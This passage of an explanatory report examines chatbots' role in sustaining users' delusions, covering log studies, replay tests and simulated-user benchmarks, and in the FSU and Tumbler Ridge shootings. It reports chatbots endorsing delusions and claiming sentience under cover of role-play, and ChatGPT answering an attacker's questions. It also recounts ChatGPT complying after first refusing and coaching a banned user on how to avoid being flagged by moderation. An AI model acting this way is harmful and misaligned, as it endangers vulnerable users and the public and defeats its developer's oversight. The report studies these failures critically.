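| Pathway | Strength of influence | Turns until half of it has faded | Average influence across the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
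| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect soon fades. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer, and after about two turns it is the stronger one. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages influenced what users wrote about as much (0.38) as the users' own earlier messages did (0.39). Chatbots' own earlier messages influenced what they wrote far more (1.09) than users' messages did (0.24).

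Mehta and colleagues conclude that people tend to set off sharp increases in delusion and that chatbots keep them going. They also think public discussion has overemphasized sycophancy. By their estimates, a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did more to sustain delusions than its agreement with the user. Developers usually consider consistency desirable and have worked to improve it.

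A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fit the logs much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, with three degrees of freedom). This is evidence against the view that the users would have written the same things whatever the chatbot said.

But this evidence is about prediction, and the researchers say it does not prove cause. Something outside the conversation can affect both sides. After a sleepless night, for example, a user might write more delusional messages for hours and also ask questions that draw delusional answers. A similar objection applies to the chatbot's influence on itself. If a user only types "go on", which endorses no delusion, the statistical model may count the chatbot's next delusional message as an effect of its earlier ones, even though the user asked for it. The table is therefore better evidence that both sides contributed than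 of how much each contributed.

### The same messages sent to different models

Moore, Mock and colleagues avoided some of these problems by replaying the conversations. They took excerpts of up to about 20 messages from the logs of 18 of these users. After each user message, the model under test was given the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. The test then continued with the original chatbot's reply, so every model replied to the same 589 histories. GPT-5.1 graded the replies for 16 behaviours.

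| Source of the replies | Delusional replies | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | Discouraged harm in 25.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | Expressed closeness to the user in 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | Facilitated harm in 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | Facilitated harm in 6.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | Discouraged harm in 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Discouraged harm in 63.2% |
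| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | Discouraged harm in 5.0% |

The share of replies rated "delusional" ranged from about one in eight to seven in ten, depending on the model. "Delusional" here covers several behaviours, including endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient. The models would have scored about the same if the user's messages alone determined the answer, so this is the best evidence so far that the model makes a large difference to whether a false belief gets support.

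The original chatbots' 86.2% is not a fair comparison, because the researchers selected excerpts in which those chatbots behaved badly. The selection also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage when they retested it, since it had produced most of the excerpts. But Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than GPT-4o even though they didn't have that disadvantage. The researchers add that the original deployments may have included instructions, memory or versions of GPT-4o that their test left out, in which case the test underestimates how badly some products behave in real use.

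Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56.0%). GPT-5.4 was sycophantic in about 21% of replies, roughly the same as GPT-4 Turbo, so on this measure OpenAI had only reversed an earlier increase. A model can score low for delusion and still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest scores but rarely discouraged people from harming themselves or others.

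The written reasoning of a larger Qwen model hints at how some of the failures happen. The model often justified a reply by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love. A user who takes this literally will not notice the qualification. One participant in the chat-log study began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

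The replay could make newer models look worse than they are, because each was given a conversation that another chatbot had already led astray. A newer model might never have let the conversation get that far, so DelusionEval in effect tests whether a model can recover from a bad start. Another concern is that the grader, GPT-5.1, comes from the same company as several of the models it graded. The study also draws on the same small group of people as the two chat-log studies, so the three are not independent.

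### Simulated users

Other researchers write the user's part themselves or have a model play it, so they can test a whole conversation that includes the chatbot's own replies. The best known of these tests is Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech released in August 2025. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes 30 conversations of 20 turns each, in which the model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker". It reports that at launch, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored over 86 points for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Kirgis and colleagues note that GPT-5 also graded the conversations, which is a reason to doubt its own score.

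In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested models in simulated 12-step conversations. Every model tended to perpetuate delusions, enable harm and offer too little help. The paper concludes that all current models have "psychogenic potential", meaning that they could bring on psychosis. That goes further than the evidence. The test shows that models will support a delusion, but because the users were simulated, it can't show whether that support would make a person psychotic.

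A model's measured contribution also depends on the simulated user. In *AI Induced Psychosis*, Hua (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did well with the characters he had written but poorly on Spiral-Bench, and concluded that it was susceptible to one type of person but not another. If so, no single number can express a model's contribution, because the same model may be fairly safe for one user and dangerous for another.

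Kirgis and colleagues, at Princeton, addressed two of the usual objections by using human graders and testing the ChatGPT website. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with Kimi K2 again playing the user. Half took place on the website, where research assistants copied the messages across by hand. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much sycophancy, escalation and other negative behaviour per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still rarely pushed back against the user. The two human graders agreed only moderately about individual behaviours, but the main results were the same with either grader's scores.

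The other half went through the API, the connection that software developers use to reach a model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour there as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times less often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way. Filters and standing instructions on the website may explain the gaps, so part of what people attribute to the model may come from the product around it. Most tests, including Spiral-Bench and DelusionEval, use the API and don't measure the product's effect.

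The researchers also found that one API model behaved in the opposite way when they retested it two months later. A company can change a model without changing its name, so a test run today may reveal little about what a user saw months earlier.

Later tests have tried to be more realistic. Moore, Mock and colleagues describe a 2026 test in which Nicholls and colleagues gave models the history of a simulated conversation and graded the 200 results by hand. In another, Aquilina and colleagues measured how much various interventions reduced delusional replies.

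OpenAI has also tested different models on the same material. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, it scored the version of GPT-5 released in October 2025 as 92% compliant with its standard, against 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who reviewed answers to such conversations found 39% fewer undesired answers from the new version than from GPT-4o. If these figures, which rest on OpenAI's own standard, are even roughly right, the chatbot's responses to people in a mental health crisis changed a great deal within months, even though the people had not changed.

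### OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the share of users to about 560,000 people a week, based on roughly 800 million users.

Small detection errors can change the estimate a lot. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users. The system can also miss people who are seriously deluded but write nothing that it detects.

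Even an exact count would not show what ChatGPT caused. Psychosis and mania occur in every society, as OpenAI points out, and any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are ill. The 0.07% includes people whose illness began years before they opened an account. It would also include a person who described her symptoms to ChatGPT and took its advice to see a doctor. Estimating the chatbot's effect would require the rate among similar people who did not use it, or who used a different version.

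OpenAI may be able to make this kind of comparison. Before a release, it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results. It could check whether signs of delusion were more common among those who had the sycophantic version. Mehta and colleagues rightly say that provoking delusions in an experiment would be unethical, but this would only require analysing records of trials the company had already run. Those trials may have been too small or too short to detect such a rare outcome, though.

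### Cause or theme?

Some clinicians doubt that chatbots cause these illnesses. Technology has long featured in delusions. A well-known 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires connected to the bed. Radio and television later played similar roles. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that such technologies shape the content of a delusion without necessarily causing it. On this view, a person who now believes that ChatGPT is sending him messages would have believed the same of the radio in 1950.

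Mehta and colleagues point to research suggesting that directly contradicting a delusion often does not work. That would also limit what comparisons between models can show, because a model that refuses to endorse a delusion might score well on every test and still leave the person just as deluded.

But a radio station broadcasts the same programme to everyone, whereas a chatbot responds to the belief the user describes and can supply new reasons for it. Soelberg could have suspected his printer without ChatGPT, but a radio would not have replied that he was right. The theme view also fits people with a long-standing illness better than people like Brooks, who gave up his belief once he had a straight answer.

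Mehta and colleagues suggest a position between the two. Odd or delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population. Whether they become a clinical problem depends on how much they preoccupy and distress people, and how firmly people hold them. A chatbot that keeps returning to a belief and confirming it could turn a passing idea into an illness, even if it didn't supply the idea. This would make the chatbot a contributing cause in someone who was already vulnerable. The researchers did not measure preoccupation or conviction, so this is still a hypothesis, though it fits their findings.

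Clinical records of patients are still scarce. Moore, Anthis and colleagues mention Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, and Pierre and colleagues' report on a single patient. *The Psychogenic Machine* recommends that health professionals routinely ask vulnerable patients about their chatbot use and record the answers. Those records would be most useful if they also noted when the symptoms began, because a delusion that was fixed before the first long conversation cannot have started in that conversation.

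## Is a chatbot at fault when it answers an attacker's questions?

The chatbot answers disputed after several recent attacks were mostly true, unlike those that support a delusion, and many would have been harmless if someone else had asked for them. In the best-documented case, the shooting at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025, OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave the suspect facts anyone could find online. A victim's widow and the state of Florida say ChatGPT should have detected where his questions were leading.

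### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 a US Army soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and the truck, which he had rigged to explode, blew up. The magazine Mother Jones reports that he had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on avoiding surveillance. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device, but he did not accuse its maker, OpenAI. The company said ChatGPT had given information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

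Like the crisis referrals in the Raine case, those warnings help OpenAI's defense only if ChatGPT gave them instead of useful information.

In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They did not name the program, so no company has replied to their account.

Questions about explosives are easier to guard against than most of the questions the FSU suspect asked. A request for help with a bomb is suspicious by itself, so a model can refuse it without knowing anything else about the user.

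### What the FSU suspect asked

Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, is accused of opening fire at the FSU student union shortly before noon on 17 April 2025. The attack killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded five or six other people, depending on the account.

Outsiders can check more of the chat record in Ikner's case than in the Raine or Soelberg cases. Court records list more than 270 OpenAI photos and conversations as exhibits, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*. Orlando Weekly reports that the Florida Phoenix, a news site, obtained more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, going back to March 2024. Even so, most readers depend on excerpts chosen by journalists and lawyers.

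On the day of the shooting, Ikner wrote about feeling worthless and suicidal. ChatGPT tried to console him, according to ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. According to Orlando Weekly, he asked this two hours before the attack, and ChatGPT described a campus lockdown, national news coverage and condolences from the president. He also asked when the last school shooting had happened and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to WTXL, a local television station, and ChatGPT answered both questions.

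In the last exchange, less than three minutes before the first victim was shot, ChatGPT explained how to make a shotgun ready to fire and offered to "tailor the answer" if the user had a different model. Mother Jones quotes this from an analysis of the logs by WCTV, another local station.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) gives a different version, alleging that ChatGPT explained the handgun that killed both men. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, agrees with WCTV in her federal lawsuit against OpenAI and Ikner (*Complaint*, 2026) that the last question was about the shotgun. She alleges that the shotgun then failed to fire and that Ikner went back to his car for the handgun, which ChatGPT had also told him how to use after he uploaded photos of the weapons.

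The difference affects how much ChatGPT contributed. If Joshi is right, the answer that has drawn the most attention did not help kill anyone, because the shotgun did not work. The help that mattered came in an earlier exchange, and how suspicious it looks depends on what Ikner had already written. Joshi also says that Ikner got both guns from his stepmother, so at least one other person's choices made the attack easier.

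Prosecutors have summarised the chats in stronger terms than the published excerpts support. According to Fortune (2026), they say that ChatGPT advised Ikner on which place and time of day would allow for the most victims. Mother Jones reports that he asked when the student union would be busiest, which students ask for ordinary reasons. The part of the reply that the Florida Attorney General quotes mentions that Friday evenings are lively but recommends nothing. The attack took place around midday on a Thursday, though the rest of the reply may have covered weekdays as well. An answer about when a building is busy is advice on killing people only if the purpose of the question is clear, and the two sides dispute whether it was clear to ChatGPT.

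### Did ChatGPT fail to connect the dots?

Joshi claims that Ikner's conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning imminent harm. She says that either ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" or OpenAI never designed it to recognise the threat. She argues that ChatGPT should have refused to continue and alerted someone who could decide whether to involve the police.

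Most of the questions have an innocent explanation when read alone.

| What Ikner asked about | An ordinary reason for asking | What it adds when read with the others |
|---|---|---|
| When the student union is busiest | Meeting friends or avoiding queues | A place and a time |
| How the country would react to a shooting at FSU | Fear of an attack, or coursework | His own campus as the scene |
| How many victims attract media attention | Interest in how the press works | A possible wish for notoriety |
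| What happened to other mass shooters | Curiosity after a news report | Thought about the consequences for himself |
| How to operate particular guns | Safe handling by an owner | Access to weapons |

Together they suggest a plan, and they came from someone who had said he was suicidal. Joshi's claim is strongest for the final morning, when many of the warning signs appeared within a few hours. If those signs were all in one conversation, ChatGPT had the earlier messages available when it explained the shotgun. The separate copies of Claude in the espionage campaign, by contrast, may each have seen only a fragment of an attack.

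Her claim is weaker for the months before the shooting. According to the Florida Attorney General, Ikner had discussed Hitler, political violence and the Oklahoma City bombing with ChatGPT. Someone who reads 13,000 messages already knowing about the shooting will find warnings in them, but many unhappy young men are interested in Nazis and guns, and very few of them shoot anyone.

OpenAI told the federal court that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. "Known" could refer to the staff or to the software. Probably no employee had read the chats, since OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the shooting. But the model had processed every message, and OpenAI also had automatic systems that checked for danger. Only two months after the FSU shooting, one of them flagged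 the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account for gun violence. It is not publicly known whether a similar system flagged Ikner's account, and finding out would help a good deal in judging what the company could have known.

False alarms are the main argument against making a chatbot act on such patterns. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many of them, and that police do not always react appropriately to the reports they get. This is a good argument against calling the police whenever a depressed user asks about guns, but a much weaker one against withholding an answer. A hunter can read the manual if ChatGPT wrongly declines to explain a shotgun, while someone may get hurt if armed officers wrongly turn up at the home of a suicidal student. A model can therefore reasonably stop helping on weaker evidence than it would need to report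 a user.

### What "available elsewhere" does and does not excuse

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT had given "factual responses" with information found "broadly across public sources on the internet", and had not encouraged or promoted illegal or harmful activity. The company had used much the same defence after Las Vegas, but had also said then that ChatGPT gave warnings. Pusateri did not mention any warnings in his statement about FSU.

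The defence is fairly strong on causation. Gun makers publish manuals, and a student can see for himself when the union fills up. Ikner could probably have found each fact elsewhere, so ChatGPT may not have been a but-for cause of the shooting. Even the timing of the last answer does little to weaken this defence, because a web search takes seconds.

The public availability of information is a weak reason for a chatbot to have provided it. Self-harm instructions are also on the internet, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for them, so the company itself does not treat public availability as sufficient. A gun shop clerk can explain how to load a shotgun, and the same explanation comes in the box. But if the customer has just asked how many people he would have to shoot to get on the news, the clerk should stop helping, even though the customer could read the instructions himself.

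Unlike a manual or a list of search results, a chatbot also picks out the few facts that fit the question and combines them. Andrea Ringrose, who assesses threats of violence in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that vulnerable people can now produce in minutes an action plan they could not have put together themselves. She calls the process "facilitated fixation". Ikner's case is only a moderate example, since his questions were simple and the attack did not need an elaborate plan.

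Tailoring is easier to see in his chats. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT identified the user's guns and ammunition from his photos. In another exchange, according to the Florida Attorney General, the user asked about using ammunition in a gun not made for it. ChatGPT warned him that this could be dangerous, then told him about a specialist product that would avoid the problem, without asking why he needed it. If this description is accurate, it is the clearest published example of ChatGPT adding something useful that he had not asked for. Information about the product was presumably public too, but he could only look for it if he knew the product existed. Nobody has publicly claimed that he bought it.

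A chatbot can also prolong the conversation. ChatGPT ended its explanation of the shotgun by offering more help, as it does after answering questions about recipes or spreadsheets. A threat assessor with psychiatric training told Mother Jones that technical answers give insecure people "a feeling of power", which reinforces their planning. This concern applies even when the information is available elsewhere, because it is about how the exchange affects the person's will to act. However, the assessor was describing about half a dozen confidential cases that outsiders cannot check. Another practitioner cautioned that such examples do not prove the technology alone can cause violence, because a shooter usually has several motives and influences.

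OpenAI says ChatGPT did not encourage the crime. The published excerpts are consistent with that if "encourage" means urging someone to act, since none of them shows ChatGPT recommending violence. Joshi goes too far in calling its part in the discussions "co-conspiring", which implies a shared plan. But ChatGPT's reply about media attention also described circumstances in which fewer victims would be enough to attract it. That may encourage someone who wants to be notorious, even if the reply is worded as neutral information.

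### Who calls it what

If Ikner is guilty, he misused ChatGPT by even the strictest definition, because he used it to prepare a killing. OpenAI has taken a similar position, telling Engadget that ChatGPT is a "general-purpose tool" and "is not responsible for this terrible crime" (*Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).

The same statement also supports calling the case a malfunction. OpenAI said that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards "to detect harmful intent". If it meant ChatGPT to notice intent like Ikner's, ChatGPT did not behave as intended when it failed to. Pusateri's defence, however, describes a product that worked normally and gave correct answers. OpenAI can argue that the evidence of intent was too faint, but it can hardly argue that the product was not meant to recognise intent. Joshi alleges that either the safeguard failed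 or OpenAI never built an adequate one.

Calling this misalignment in the broad sense would require evidence that training had taught the model to judge each question separately, or to keep offering help regardless of what came earlier in the conversation. Nobody has published such evidence about the version of ChatGPT that Ikner used, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT had an aim of its own.

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, blames the model directly. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He attributed this view to his prosecutors, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). But a person who told a stranger when a student union is busy would not normally be charged. Prosecutors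 would have to show that the person understood the plan and meant to help. Uthmeier's comparison assumes that ChatGPT understood, which is the point in dispute.

In some cases, a company cannot rely on the argument that every question looked innocent to the model. Finnish authorities say a boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds of chatbot queries over nearly four months, some about stabbing and hiding evidence. The Florida Attorney General alleges that a man linked to the deaths of two University of South Florida students in 2026 got advice from ChatGPT on disposing of bodies. A novelist might ask about that too, but most people have no everyday reason to.

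### What happens when testers mention violence

In late March 2026, a Mother Jones reporter tested ChatGPT by asking how to keep a common type of rifle working reliably, without giving a reason. ChatGPT gave seven pieces of advice and offered to adapt them to his weapon. In early April he added that he planned to practise "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time". He got another list, and a reassurance that with the right approach the gun would "handle it well".

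Neither answer is strong evidence of a failed safeguard. Rifle owners often ask about reliability, and the added remark could describe a shooting competition. The March trial mainly shows how easily a user can hide their purpose.

ChatGPT's response in a later test by the same magazine is harder to defend. The reporter, Mark Follman, mentioned notorious school massacres while asking which rifle to choose, and said that other shooters had used the one he was considering. ChatGPT replied that it was widely praised and "could be a great choice for your needs", according to an extract in Longreads. The question itself contained the warning, so the model did not have to connect separate clues. The test took place about a year after the FSU shooting, and after OpenAI had said publicly that it was improving its safeguards.

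These examples come from one tester, so they cannot be used to calculate how often ChatGPT gives bad answers. A senior industry figure told Mother Jones that recent training had improved ChatGPT's guardrails, which may be true even if some bad answers remain. OpenAI declined the magazine's request to interview a safety leader and did not answer specific questions about how the company handles the risk of violence.

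The low rate at which chatbots discouraged violence in Moore, Anthis and colleagues' chat logs does not supply one either, because the logs come only from cases of reported harm. The Florida Attorney General cites a 2025 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as teenagers. They found that ChatGPT typically gave a cursory warning and then detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The study did not cover attacks on other people, but it shows that a chatbot can warn and assist in the same conversation.

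A different study could test Joshi's claim by ending many conversations with the same question about a shotgun, including remarks like Ikner's in half of them, and comparing how often the model answered in each half. If it answered equally often in both, it would be failing to use the warnings, as Joshi says ChatGPT did. If it refused every time, hunters with the same question would get no answer.

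### Florida's three actions against OpenAI

Uthmeier opened an investigation into OpenAI in early April 2026 and made it a criminal one on 21 April. According to Fortune, his prosecutors subpoenaed the company's policies on reporting crimes and its policies and training materials on users who threaten others. OpenAI denied responsibility and said it had passed information about the suspect's account to the police on its own initiative. By the start of December, the investigation had apparently not led to charges against the company.

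On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (WGCU, 2026). The civil suit accuses the company and Sam Altman of deceiving consumers, creating a public nuisance and selling a dangerous product. Only a few paragraphs cover the FSU shooting, alongside allegations about children's data, false medical information and suicides. In September, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that a federal judge had returned the case to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction.

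On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and prolonging conversations. He bases much of his argument on newer events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). In October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction as a request and mentioned no ruling.

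Little in this request would clearly have changed what happened at FSU. Ikner was an adult and was using an existing model. A ban on prolonging conversations might have prevented the offer to tailor the answer about the shotgun, but probably not the answer itself. When Uthmeier announced the lawsuit in June, he said OpenAI should alert the police when users seek information about committing violent crimes. That is closer to Joshi's complaint, but the restrictions WLRN lists do not include such a duty.

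Joshi's lawsuit and those of other victims are in federal court. Joshi is suing both OpenAI and Ikner, while *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, filed by survivor Madison Askins, names OpenAI and Altman but not Ikner. In October, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The company also raised free-speech and product-law arguments. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs amended their claims and that OpenAI asked for dismissal again in late November.

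Ikner's own trial has been postponed again and is now due to begin on 8 June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). He faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, and the state is seeking the death penalty. In October his lawyers asked for everything Florida has collected on OpenAI, including anything that might help him on "guilt or penalty", according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. Lawyers for both sides argued over that evidence at a hearing in December. The request is awkward for the state because its attorney general says that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person, and Ikner's lawyers could quote him to a jury as a reason to spare their client's life.

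## Why are the user, the model and the company all blamed for the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

OpenAI staff reviewed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, and some of them reportedly wanted to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account, and Mother Jones reports that the chatbot advised her on how to avoid another ban. In the Florida State University case, probably no OpenAI employee read Phoenix Ikner's conversations before the shooting.

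### From the ban to the lawsuits

Tumbler Ridge is a remote town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. Van Rootselaar was 18 when she attacked its secondary school.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system flagged her account. Staff reviewed it, and the company banned it without telling the police |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | She used a second account |
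| 10 February 2026 | She killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five pupils and an educator at the school, then herself |
| 21 February | The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban and the debate inside OpenAI |
| 26 February | OpenAI disclosed the second account in a letter to the Canadian government |
| April | Sam Altman apologised to the town, and victims' families filed seven lawsuits |
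| 2 September | Pupils, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more |
| 21 September | British Columbia and the local school district sued |
| 24 September and 19 November | Mother Jones published its two reports on her conversations |
| 3 December | A federal judge in California refused to keep most of the conversations sealed |

The parties label these events differently. OpenAI treated them as misuse from the start and banned Van Rootselaar for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The families who sued in April accuse the company of negligence and of supplying a defective product, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). British Columbia accuses OpenAI of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and wants it to change ChatGPT and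 help pay for a new school, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Mother Jones calls the chatbot's behaviour an example of what the industry "euphemistically" calls misalignment.

David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for the 30 September lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). His party then lost an election, and Niki Sharma, the departing attorney general, asked the incoming government to confirm that it would continue the province's lawsuit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

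### What the user did

Van Rootselaar's part is the least disputed. She planned and carried out the attack. If the published excerpts are genuine, she also misused ChatGPT by the strictest definition, because she used it to get help with weapons while imagining attacks in which she was the killer. She went back to it after the ban, and when it refused a request, she often tried again until it answered.

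Van Rootselaar may have had human help. In October 2026 the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant of Bellingham, Washington, for conspiracy to commit murder. Prosecutors allege that Bryant gave her advice and money during the six months before the shooting, and that the two talked every day on Discord, a messaging service. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. The court documents do not mention ChatGPT, but Mother Jones points out that the alleged Discord conversations covered some of the same topics as her ChatGPT conversations, including guns, possible targets and online fame.

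If the allegation is true, a person who knew about the plan was giving her some of the support that the plaintiffs say came from ChatGPT. That would make it harder to show that the shooting wouldn't have happened without ChatGPT. It wouldn't excuse ChatGPT's answers, and the person and ChatGPT together may have done more to keep the plan going than either would have alone.

Van Rootselaar also had a history of behavioural problems and psychiatric hospitalisations. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour. OpenAI was therefore not the only organisation with some warning, though it probably had the most detailed one.

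### What ChatGPT told her, by Mother Jones's account

Nearly everything the public knows about ChatGPT's role in the shooting comes from Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) and the magazine's November report. Its reporter says he reviewed material from Van Rootselaar's chat history and spoke to people with knowledge of the matter. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine does not disclose its sources. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

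The reports describe several kinds of help.

- In August 2025 she asked for a scenario in which she attacked a college campus. ChatGPT refused, then wrote it after she changed the request slightly. It described how a particular gun would perform in a crowded classroom and estimated the casualties.
- That autumn it praised a homemade ammunition magazine with her name on it as "super cute", and weeks later offered to help her fix a fault in it.
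- In December it declined a question about another gun part, citing "safety reasons", then answered when she tried again.
- It agreed with her that she was immoral, sadistic and fixated on death.
- On the day of the attack she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. ChatGPT answered from published research and well-known massacres.

The last answer probably contributed least. Like what ChatGPT told Ikner, it was something anyone could have looked up, and by then the shooter had presumably decided to act. The questions about gun parts are more ambiguous, since a hobbyist might ask some of them. The request in August is much harder to see as innocent, because she had named herself as the attacker.

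When a model refuses a question and then answers it a moment later, at least one of the two replies is wrong. In the August scenario, the refusal was clearly right and the answer was a malfunction. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's December refusal was overcautious and that its second reply contained only ordinary advice about materials, but only by ignoring the months of conversation before the question. It is unclear how much of that history ChatGPT could access when it answered.

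OpenAI had some safeguards, since ChatGPT sometimes refused and an automated system caught the first account. This counts against the plaintiffs' statement, quoted by Dupré in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, that the safeguards "did not fail; they did not exist". However, Mother Jones reports that the refusals were easy to overcome.

Jay Edelson, who represents the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs and the Raine family, rejects the comparison with a search engine. He described ChatGPT as "technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The families blame the design of GPT-4o, the model also at issue in the Raine case. One complaint alleges that OpenAI built it to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts.

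British Columbia, like the Raines, objects that OpenAI's behaviour rules told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". The province adds that OpenAI introduced a "red line" against violence only in December 2025. However, Tom's Hardware reports that the rules also required ChatGPT to refuse when a user signalled illicit intent. If Van Rootselaar's requests signalled such intent, ChatGPT broke the rules by answering, and the instruction to assume good intentions explains only part of what went wrong.

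### When the model suggests the way round

People usually think of a jailbreak as a user defeating a safeguard. The espionage campaign fits this description because the operators apparently made up their own cover story.

Mother Jones describes an exchange from the summer of 2025 in which Van Rootselaar, using her second account, told ChatGPT about the ban and what had led to it, but claimed that the scenario had not been real. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI's moderation would flag such content, then advised her on how to present violent material so that she would "never get flagged again". ChatGPT therefore suggested a way around the safeguards, and she didn't have to find one herself. The magazine writes that ChatGPT "offered" these tips, which suggests she had not asked for them, but only the full exchange could confirm that.

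Jailbreaks usually target a model's trained refusals, but this advice also affected the company's monitoring, which exists partly to catch what the refusals miss. ChatGPT was helping a user avoid that monitoring, so its mistake could also keep the company from noticing the problem and stepping in.

OpenAI also cannot say that ChatGPT lacked the relevant information, at least in this exchange, because Van Rootselaar told it that OpenAI had already banned her over violent content. In the Raine case, ChatGPT also suggested a pretext to someone it had reason to worry about, but Adam had not told it about a ban.

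An innocent user could have asked Van Rootselaar's question. A crime novelist whom OpenAI had banned by mistake might well ask what had gone wrong, and would deserve an explanation. ChatGPT could have told either of them to appeal to OpenAI, which would have helped the novelist and sent Van Rootselaar back to the people who had banned her.

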